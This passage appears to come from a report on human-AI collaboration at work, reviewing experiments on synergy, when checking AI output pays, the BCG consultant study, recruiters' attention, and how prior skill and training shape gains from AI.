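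Both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. A plausible reason is that each can do the part it is better at. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on a report's figures and 60% on its recommendations, while the analyst is right 70% of the time on figures and 90% on recommendations. If the AI handles the figures and the analyst the recommendations, each part gets the higher accuracy, and nobody has to guess which of two answers is right. However, the statistical evidence for synergy is modest (p = 0.031). A result this strong would arise by luck about once in 32 tests, and the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test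 in new experiments.

An earlier analysis by the same team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. It covered 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which also tested the AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The average result was 0.19 for creative tasks and −0.27 for decisions, though the gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, so the association with division of labour comes almost entirely from the newer studies.

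In the strongest pattern found in 2024, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments found both results. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. If people's errors on the reviews were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, and they needed 69% to match its accuracy.

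Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may also contribute. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and the medical studies suggest that they tend to keep their own answers. That habit hurts results when the AI is stronger, but it helps when the person is stronger, because accepting only the AI's most convincing corrections is then enough for synergy.

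### Two experiments in which the pair did better

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found synergy in a task that businesses perform every day, deciding how much stock to order. In a classroom game, 69 participants managed products based on real sales data and tried to maximise profit. Order too little and they lost sales; order too much and they paid to store the surplus. A standard mathematical formula recommended an order in each period. The researchers compared three ways of working and assigned them to products at random, so that a participant used a different one for each product:

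- The participant saw the formula's recommendation and decided.
- The participant also saw a recommendation and explanation from a large language model, which had itself seen the formula's, and then decided.
- The model decided, and the participant could give it general guidance every four periods.

Participants who saw the model's advice and made the decision themselves earned about 10% more than the model alone or participants without it, whichever earned more. When the model decided and participants only gave guidance, they did no better than people without the model. With the same people and the same model, the benefit thus depended on who made the final decision. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change which arrangement works better.

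Participants seem to have added information that the model missed. Some orders never arrived, but the formula continued to count them as on their way, and the model sometimes didn't correct this. Participants noticed and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand, and for a blazer they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached.

A higher average doesn't prove that any individual achieved synergy. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the participants score 40 alone and the other half score 60. If the weaker ones copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average with AI is 55, which beats both the AI's 50 and the participants' average of 50 alone. But nobody has beaten both the AI's score and their own. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. If 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own work and the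 AI's, but only 40% score below it when working with the AI, at least 30% must have achieved synergy. By this method, at least 30–60% of participants achieved synergy, depending on the product. However, the average individual gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products and slightly negative for another. The participants were volunteers in a class with nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that synergy can occur than of how often it would occur in a purchasing department.

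*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a second positive case. It analyses data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. People alone got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either, which is the evidence of synergy. People also gained from a much weaker model that got 39% right by itself. The paper's headline estimates of "synergy", 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker model, measure improvement over the person alone, which this report calls augmentation.

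The gains extended to questions that the AI could not answer alone, so people were not just copying its answers. Conversation may explain this, because two partners who exchange ideas can reach an answer that neither had at first. The 97% and 88% ceilings in the table apply only if the analyst chooses between two finished answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received one-way advice from an AI. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast supports the idea that conversation helps, but the datasets also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model would leave less for people to add on questions like these.

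### Why synergy and complements in production can come apart

The inventory experiment also shows that a pair can achieve synergy without being complements in production. It happens to contain all four cells for the participant and the language model, since the researchers also ran the formula alone and the model with the formula. These are the average profit scores:

| | No language model | Language model |
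|---|---|---|
| **No participant** | 0.376 | 0.482 |
| **Participant** | 0.466 | 0.534 |

The score is highest when the participant and the model are combined, so there is synergy. But the model adds 0.106 without a participant and only 0.068 with one. The interaction is −0.038, which makes the two partial substitutes on this measure. Baek and colleagues did not test this interaction, and the estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, but it fits their account of how people helped. The participants and the model both corrected the formula's mistakes about changing demand, seasons and lost orders, so each had less to correct when the other was present.

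When a person and an AI are both already good at a task, complementarity can be a much harder test than synergy. Synergy requires their joint gain to exceed the larger of their separate gains, while complementarity requires it to exceed the sum. Amin and colleagues describe a case that would meet the harder test, in which a doctor and an AI have different evidence about a rare disease. Neither has enough evidence to justify treatment, so each one's evidence has no value by itself, but the combined evidence is enough to treat the patient.

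The opposite case, complementarity without synergy, is common in firms because one task is only part of the work. Suppose 20 of a client's customers are about to leave, and a phone call from an account manager would persuade any of them to stay. The manager can identify 14 of them and the AI can identify 18. The manager adds nothing to the AI's list, so there is no synergy in identifying customers. But the manager still has to make the calls, so using AI raises the number of customers kept from 14 to 18, whereas AI without the manager would keep none. The manager and the AI are therefore complements in keeping customers, which an experiment on identifying them would not show.

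The pooled experiments usually held people's training and the workflow fixed, so they don't show whether changing either would raise the gain from AI. Their average shortfall of 0.35 therefore doesn't refute the claim that AI's value depends on skill and organisation.

### When a firm should compare with AI alone

AI alone is the right comparison when the firm could let the AI do the task without a person. If the law requires a qualified person to decide, or safety or ethics rules out full automation, the firm is choosing between a person with AI and one without it, so augmentation is the relevant measure. Vaccaro and colleagues made this point in 2024. A firm that can automate only part of the work should make the comparison for that part. In the example of the departing customers, it should use the AI's list unchanged and have the manager make the calls.

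The comparison should also include cost. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects that the usual definition of synergy ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed to get it. Suppose the analyst who raised accuracy from 85% to 87% costs €20 per prediction. Over 100 predictions, the firm pays €2,000 to avoid two errors, so the analyst is worth paying for only if an error costs more than €1,000. Because synergy is measured relative to how each performs alone, two poor performers can achieve it and still be too inaccurate to use. It is also impossible with an AI that never makes a mistake, since a person cannot improve on its accuracy.

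Ferrario and colleagues also note that a firm can measure synergy only after it knows the right answers. So it can't tell from a new prediction alone whether to trust the analyst or the AI more. The consulting firm could run a test on last year's customers, whose decisions it already knows. The AI would predict those decisions alone, and analysts who haven't seen the outcomes would predict them with and without AI. The firm would need to repeat the test after a major change to the model or the analysts' training.

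Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because some errors cost far more than others. In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the analyst using it is right 85% of the time. Suppose an ordinary error costs €100 and a serious one €10,000. If one of the AI's 10 errors in 100 predictions is serious, using it alone costs €10,900. If the analyst catches that error but adds six ordinary ones, the 15 errors cost €1,500. The analyst's time costs another €2,000, bringing the total to €3,500, so the less accurate pair saves the firm €7,400.

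## Judgement about when to rely on AI output

The consulting firm could decide whether to keep its analyst only because it knew that an ordinary error cost €100 and a serious one €10,000. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use "judgement" to mean working out what outcomes are worth. They distinguish it from prediction, which fills in missing information, and argue that recent AI has mainly made prediction cheaper. For example, an AI might predict that a customer has a 30% chance of leaving, but whether to offer a discount also depends on what the customer is worth and how other customers would react if they heard about it. They focus on decisions whose aims nobody can describe fully enough for a computer to follow.

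Judgement also includes deciding whether an AI output is good enough to act on. This requires weighing the consequences of acting on a wrong output and predicting how likely the output is to be wrong. Someone can know exactly what the consequences of an error would be and still be bad at spotting one.

### Whether cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

If predictions become cheap, firms will base more decisions on them. Each decision needs someone who knows what the possible outcomes are worth, so judgement should become more valuable, just as cheap coffee raises the demand for milk. In another model by the same economists, summarised in The Living Library's *prediction judgment and complexity*, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and has to think about what the risky one would yield in each situation. Prediction and judgement are complements in this model as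 long as judgement is not too difficult.

The argument assumes that better predictions make a person's judgement more useful, which is true of only some kinds of judgement. Suppose a client can keep its present product and earn 10, or launch a new one that earns 20 if demand is strong and loses 14 if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, so a launch earns 3 on average, and without a forecast the client keeps its present product. With a perfect forecast, it launches only when demand is strong. Now suppose one launch in five has a hidden opportunity worth an extra 20, and another one in five has a hidden cost of 20. Only a person with good judgement can spot either.

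- Spotting hidden opportunities is worth 2.6 per decision without a forecast, because it leads the client to make launches it would otherwise have missed. With the forecast it is worth nothing. The client already launches when demand is strong, and when demand is weak even the extra 20 doesn't make a launch worthwhile.
- Spotting hidden costs is worth nothing without a forecast, because the client wasn't going to launch anyway. With the forecast it is worth 1, because it prevents some bad launches.

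The forecast therefore makes one kind of judgement more valuable and the other less, and their combined value falls from 2.6 to 1. Agrawal and colleagues draw the same distinction between hidden opportunities and hidden costs, and conclude that not all human judgement will complement AI. For a firm that acts on AI recommendations, the example suggests looking for people who can see what is wrong with an attractive plan.

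The argument also assumes that AI can't supply the judgement itself, which is harder to defend. A model may be able to learn an aim from examples even if nobody can write it down as a rule, and developers already train language models to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If a partner has accepted or rejected 2,000 draft reports, a model might be able to predict the next decision from that record. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, people learn the value of an action only by experiencing the result. If the firm records those results, a model can learn from them too.

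*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with management consultants, gives a small indication of how well this might work, because both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the consultants' answers. In more than 97% of cases, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on whether a recommendation was correct. But it gave much higher scores for quality, where there was no right answer. Consultants working without AI averaged 7.1 out of 10 from GPT-4 and 4.4 from the human graders, though both scored consultants with AI higher. A firm that used GPT-4's quality grades to decide which drafts were ready for clients would have accepted work that people thought poor.

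Newer models may match human grades more closely, so a firm shouldn't assume that routine judgement will stay scarce. That assumption is safer for decisions with few precedents, such as whether to enter a new market, and when the firm changes its aims. If the partner decides to serve smaller clients who want shorter reports, a model trained on the 2,000 earlier decisions will still predict the partner's old preferences.

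### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI's output is wrong 10% of the time, an error costs the firm $500, and checking one output costs $20. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $500 = $40 per check, which is more than the check costs. A reviewer who catches 30% saves only $15, so the firm would do better to skip the check. The reviewer has to catch at least 40% of errors to cover the cost of checking.

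This calculation assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct output into a wrong one. If the better reviewer did this to 5% of correct outputs, the new errors would cost an average of $22.50 per check. After paying $20 for the check, the firm would lose $2.50.

Choosing what to check can matter as much as skill at checking. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 outputs with 10 errors and can pick out 25 doubtful outputs that contain 8 of those errors. The better reviewer gains the firm $2,000 by checking all 100, but $2,700 by checking only the doubtful ones. Even the reviewer who catches 30% of errors now gains the firm $700 by checking only those 25. A firm may therefore gain more from helping staff to recognise doubtful outputs than from telling them to check everything.

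Skill at checking complements AI only if AI output contains more errors the reviewer can catch than the work it replaces. If analysts make errors in 2% of their own drafts, the better reviewer would save only $8 per check, less than the check costs, so the firm wouldn't pay for it. After the cost of the check, the reviewer's skill is then worth nothing without AI and $20 per draft with it. If analysts, like the AI, are wrong 10% of the time, the skill is worth $20 with or without AI, and the interaction is zero. If the AI makes fewer errors than the analysts, AI and checking skill become substitutes.

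Accepting AI output without checking it can therefore be good judgement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a 2023 writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. Doing so is sensible when the text is usually good and mistakes do little harm, but careless when the text is advice to a client, so counting edits can't show whether someone relied on AI sensibly.

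### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The experiment with management consultants took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. It involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants without management duties, most of them early in their careers. All first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short guide to writing prompts (videos and documents). Good performance could affect their bonuses and promotion.

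About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming and market analysis to writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. BCG and the researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

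| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. The 31% and 11% figures compare scores on the first task with later scores using AI. Some people in the lower half had done unusually badly on the first task and would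 have improved anyway, so the figures probably exaggerate how much more the weaker consultants gained.

On the brand case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. BCG reports this as a 23% fall, relative to the 84.5% who were right without AI. At least one in six consultants who would have solved the case alone got it wrong with GPT-4, and more than one in four did with GPT-4 and the guide. Graders who didn't know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even among those that were wrong. A partner who judged drafts by how well they were argued would have been more likely to approve a wrong recommendation if it was written with AI.

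The guide slightly raised quality on the shoe tasks (p = 0.014). On the brand case, consultants with the guide were right less often than those with GPT-4 alone, but this evidence is weaker (p = 0.08). No one in the experiment received the guide without GPT-4. However, a guide to prompting should make little difference to people who have nothing to prompt, so the group without AI is a reasonable stand-in. On that assumption, the guide and GPT-4 were complements on the shoe tasks and perhaps substitutes on the brand case. The guide taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show whether teaching them when to doubt it would have helped.

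Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, and a current one might well find the clues in the interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier", and note that any task may move inside it when a new model comes out. The result is therefore poor evidence of which tasks AI fails at today, but better evidence that skilled people can follow a convincing wrong answer in their own field. Because the researchers chose a single case to mislead the model, the 19-point difference doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting.

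### Quality on ordinary tasks

In a German experiment, Mathias Klier and colleagues asked employees of the machinery maker Liebherr to find information, summarise content and develop ideas, some with generative AI and some without. The tasks were not designed to mislead the AI. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* reports that AI made many tasks much faster, but that its effect on quality depended on the task. Employees who performed worse without AI gained the most. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, from the partner university KIT in Karlsruhe, adds that results became more alike and possibly less original.

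Using AI to find information can improve the quality of the results, even though someone who doesn't yet know a subject is badly placed to notice a wrong answer about it. In a randomised trial with public-sector staff, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people who used AI to get information from complex documents did so 34% faster and with 17% higher quality. Most participants said they edited the AI's output using their own knowledge. They could also check it against the documents, which may have mattered as much as what they already knew.

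AI can also make people worse at checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had a negative effect when people checked software requirements (written descriptions of what a program should do) for flaws, and that it didn't save them significant time.

### Whether better AI makes people less attentive

In the checking example, a fall in the AI's error rate from 10% to 2% would cut the better reviewer's saving from $40 to $8, so the firm should stop checking. An employee can likewise decide that checking a better AI isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows that this can make a person with a better AI less accurate than a person with a worse one.

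Suppose a recruiter earns $1 for each correct decision about a job applicant, and that reading an application carefully always leads to the right decision but takes effort worth 20 cents to the recruiter. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it loses 25 cents on average, so the recruiter reads the application. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, following it loses only 15 cents, so the recruiter stops reading and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

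The example depends on careful reading being very effective. If it raised accuracy only to 90%, the recruiter wouldn't read carefully with either AI, and the better AI would give better decisions. The example also depends on the pay. At $2 per correct decision, following the better AI would lose 30 cents, and the recruiter would go back to reading every application.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them which they had. They practised with feedback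 on the first 12 applications. The other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20, on top of an hourly wage that averaged about $40.

Recruiters using an AI that was 75% accurate made more accurate decisions on average than those using one that was 85% accurate. They also spent more time on each application and followed the AI's advice less often. However, the difference in recruiters' accuracy was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that accounted for their confidence. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that a better AI reduces recruiters' effort than that it worsens their decisions.

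In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than those without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the BCG experiment, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The results don't support the claim that recruiters did better with no AI.

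Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage of the 75% AI. They did better with it than less experienced recruiters did, but worse than them with the 85% and perfect AIs. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the advice was often wrong but hurt when it was usually right. This is a general tendency to overrule the AI rather than an ability to tell which advice to overrule. The comparison is also fragile because only 28% of recruiters reported little experience, or about 11 in each of the four groups.

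### Poor judgement or poorly designed tasks and incentives

The BCG consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case were chosen at random, so they should have been as capable as the colleagues without it, who solved the case 84.5% of the time. They failed more often because they stopped using some of that ability when the AI offered them an answer, not because they lacked expertise. Pay is not an obvious explanation, since the incentives rewarded good work and the firm doesn't normally assess consultants on speed. But consultants could move on as soon as they finished the case, which gave them some reason to stop early.

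It might have helped if the firm had asked consultants to read the interviews and write down what mattered before they opened the AI. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a tool that requires people to engage with a task before it unlocks the AI. However, the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they lost accuracy mainly by sticking to wrong answers. Thinking first is likely to help most where people are better than the AI, as on the brand case, and could do harm where the AI is better.

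In the recruiter experiment, incentives could explain the results for the 85% AI. The bonus was worth at most about 63 cents for each of the 32 applications, so recruiters had little reason to work hard at improving on advice that was usually right. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or more engaging tasks might keep people attentive, but the experiment didn't test either idea.

Some recruiters overruled the perfect AI even though following it every time would have earned them the full bonus with no effort, so incentives don't explain their choice. They may not have believed the instructions, although the practice round had shown them that the AI was right. They seem to have lacked judgement about when to rely on AI, and in this case trusted it too little.

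A firm can find out why its reviewers miss errors in AI drafts by planting known errors and testing what helps reviewers catch them. Suppose they catch 30%. If a bonus for each error found raises this to 80%, they already had the skill but lacked a reason to use it. If the bonus doesn't help but showing them the source documents next to the draft does, the task was badly designed. If neither helps, the firm needs to train its reviewers or find better ones, and if each check costs $20, it should stop paying for reviews in the meantime.

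## Prior skill and training

Paying to train reviewers makes sense only if skilled people get more out of AI and training can give people that skill. Studies of AI at work often mix up three questions: whether AI helps less skilled people more, whether skill in using AI differs from skill in the job, and whether training can supply either skill. A firm needs separate answers because, for instance, AI could help beginners most even if a lesson in using it increased everyone's gain.

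A four-cell test of prior skill compares skilled and unskilled people, each with and without AI. Researchers can give AI to a random half of a mixed group, but they can't randomly assign experience. If AI helps experienced people more, the reason could be their experience or something that goes with it, such as better clients.

### Beginners gained most in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small-business owners by chat. The company introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It used OpenAI's GPT-3, now several generations old, to propose replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could estimate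 its effect using difference-in-differences. They found that the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant arrived. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour. The highest fifth showed no significant change in output, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Similarly, agents in their first month gained most, and agents with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with AI performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. In this job, skill and AI were substitutes, because AI added more for less skilled agents.

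The assistant's training may explain why. Its developer started with GPT-3 and trained it further on the company's chats, giving more weight to those by the best agents. Each chat was labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The model could therefore learn habits that experts follow but can't explain, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. When a customer raised a similar problem, a new agent saw the kind of reply an expert might have sent, along with links to the relevant technical documents. Experts saw much the same suggestions but needed them less.

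Other results fit this account. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. AI also saved the most time on moderately rare problems. An individual agent seldom sees these, but the company's records contained enough examples for the model to learn from.

A beginner's gain therefore seems to have come partly from skill that other people in the company already had. AI can substitute for an individual agent's skill even if it complements the company's stock of expert conversations. The study doesn't test whether it does complement that stock, because every version of the assistant learned from the best agents. If it does, a company's assistant might get worse at new kinds of problem once the company stopped developing experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline during their study, but the best agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, which would leave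 it fewer original answers to learn from.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all in their first year, saw an AI assistant's diagnosis of each customer's problem and a proposed solution. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as they did when agents had no access. The effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats.

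The agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment gained the most. Those in the top fifth did worse with AI. They received lower ratings, and more of their customers returned within three days. Good luck before the experiment can't explain this, because equally lucky agents without AI would have declined just as much. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer. However, Alibaba's system assigns chats partly by agents' past performance, so the top fifth may also have had different customers from the rest.

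### Strong businesses gained more in Kenya

A field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs found the opposite pattern. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4-based assistant questions over WhatsApp. It typically answered each question with three to five suggestions, with reasons and advice on how to carry them out. The other owners received a business guide, which only one participant mentioned when describing changes to their business. The researchers then asked about revenue and profit four times over two months.

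The researchers combined revenue and profit into a single index and found no clear average effect: the estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. They had also planned in advance to analyse separately the owners whose businesses performed above and below the median before the experiment. The assistant raised the performance of the stronger businesses by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, and reduced that of the weaker ones by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 8%.

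The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.007) than for the gain (p = 0.07). The version later published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, therefore reports that weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse and that stronger ones "may have" gained more than 15%. An article from Columbia Business School omits that qualification and quotes David Holtz, one of the researchers, as saying, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

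To find out why the effects differed, Otis and colleagues compared the messages that strong and weak owners exchanged with the assistant. Both groups asked about similar topics, and owners received about two dozen suggestions each on average. A computer model trained to tell strong owners from weak ones did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' questions or the assistant's answers.

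Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. Without AI, 39% of the weaker owners mentioned lower prices or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. With AI, the share was 11.8 percentage points higher. Stronger owners with AI described changes more specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming equipment in an internet café.

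### Why choosing advice may need more skill than using a reply

Suppose a café owner asks an AI how to earn more and receives five suggestions. One would raise monthly profit by $100, and each of the other four would lower it by $50. An owner who picks one at random loses $20 a month on average. An owner who finds the good one 60% of the time gains $40 on average. Skill at choosing is worth $60 a month with the AI and nothing without it, at least if the owner has no other source of advice, so the skill and the AI are complements. If the AI had offered only the good suggestion, both owners would have gained $100, and skill at choosing would have been worth nothing.

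This could explain why strong performers gained more in Kenya but not in customer support. A support agent can simply send a suitable reply, whereas a business owner has to work out which suggestions fit the business and then carry them out. The similar questions and answers in Kenya are good evidence that the difference arose after the owners received the advice, but they don't show whether it arose in choosing the advice or in carrying it out. Otis and colleagues measured past revenue and profit, not judgement, and owners of stronger businesses may have had more money to act on good ideas. The comparison of business changes was also exploratory and doesn't prove that price cuts and advertising caused the losses.

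Support agents also have to choose which suggestions to follow, and those in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study followed only 38% on average. But a poor reply usually wastes only a few minutes, and the customer's response may reveal the mistake at once. An owner who cuts prices may wait weeks for a result and then be unable to tell a bad decision from a slow month. The support agents' tool was also trained on successful conversations in the same job, while the Kenyan assistant's only information about each business came from its owner.

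In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem, but not to act on the solution, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education but didn't close it. This suggests that business subject matter alone doesn't favour skilled people. AI may be able to supply much of a good written answer to someone who would struggle to put it into practice.

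A direct test would keep the type of business and the AI model the same and change only how much choosing the owner has to do. Researchers would randomly assign owners to receive a list of suggestions, a single recommendation based on their answers to questions about their business, or no AI. If the single recommendation removed the weaker owners' losses, choosing was the problem. If those owners still did worse, researchers would need to look at money, time or the quality of the advice. Holtz reports some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice, which fits either explanation because a coach can help people both choose advice and act on it.

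### Whether skill in using AI is separate from skill in the job

Some people may get more out of AI because they are good at using it, regardless of how much they know about the work. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan call this ability "AI Interaction Competence", which consists of writing precise requests, checking the answers, and improving them over several rounds.

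Anand and Idan ran an experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students had three days to learn how large language models work, with at least three hours of study a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources, such as textbooks, videos and other people, except language models. The students then took an exam, to which they could bring one page of notes, so the experiment measured what they had learned rather than how well they performed while using AI.

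Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 56% on average and those without it scored 48%, a difference of 8 percentage points, or about 17%. However, 20 students without ChatGPT and 9 with it dropped out before the exam. The true gain is larger than 8 points if the least motivated left, because the remaining students without ChatGPT were then unusually keen, but smaller if strong students left because they had better things to do.

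Scores also varied more with ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 26 points compared with 23 for the other students. Anand and Idan report that among novices, who had answered fewer than 8 of 15 questions correctly before the study, the standard deviation was 47% higher with ChatGPT. Interaction skill predicted which students gained most from AI, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Novices gained more than advanced students only if they had high interaction skill.

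This is evidence for a separate skill, but it depends on a measure that Anand and Idan describe inconsistently. They list interaction competence among students' self-ratings in a survey, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour rather than asking students to rate it. A self-rating could reflect confidence or frequent use of ChatGPT. If the measure was based on how students used ChatGPT during the study, those without it would have no comparable score. The students were also learning about language models, and someone who has used them a lot may know better what to ask about them, so the skill that helped here may not help a student of contract law.

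The Kenyan experiment gives reason to doubt that experience with AI is enough. Owners who had used ChatGPT before gained no more from the assistant than those who hadn't. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions, but the strong owners differed in how they turned the answers into decisions. Perhaps "skill in using AI" combines two abilities that a firm should treat separately. People can learn to write a clear request without knowing much about a particular job, but they often need to know the job well to recognise a bad answer.

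Anand and Idan also tested whether guidance could make up for a lack of interaction skill. They gave some of the novices who had ChatGPT a roadmap listing the main topics and the order in which to study them. These students scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 38% and 22 points for novices who had ChatGPT alone. The roadmap helped students with little interaction skill the most. Both the higher average and the greater benefit for less skilled users were significant only at the 10% level, so they may be due to chance. Requiring another group of novices to study for an extra hour a day made no difference.

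The guidance test compared people who studied with neither AI nor the roadmap, with AI alone, and with both. Nobody studied with the roadmap alone. A list of topics in a sensible order could help a novice with a textbook just as much, in which case the roadmap would be useful but not a complement to AI. Anand and Idan also recommend that firms train staff in prompting and checking for 60 to 90 minutes, and write that this can raise the performance of the weakest, but their experiment didn't include any such training.

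### Better performance without lasting knowledge

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether people who use AI for unfamiliar work learn to do the work themselves. They ran the study with BCG consultants in the spring of 2024. Of the 573 who began, 487 completed two of three data-science tasks: cleaning and analysing data with code, judging statistical analyses, and predicting football results. Consultants had about 90 minutes for each task. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would give wrong answers if a consultant simply gave it the questions.

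Researchers randomly assigned consultants to use either ChatGPT with GPT-4 or ordinary web resources. Both groups first received a 15-to-20-minute lesson. The ChatGPT group's lesson covered how to ask ChatGPT for help with technical problems, and the other group's covered Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table gives the consultants' scores relative to the data scientists', in percentage points.

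| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain | Gain for consultants comfortable with coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 51 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 16 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | 27 |

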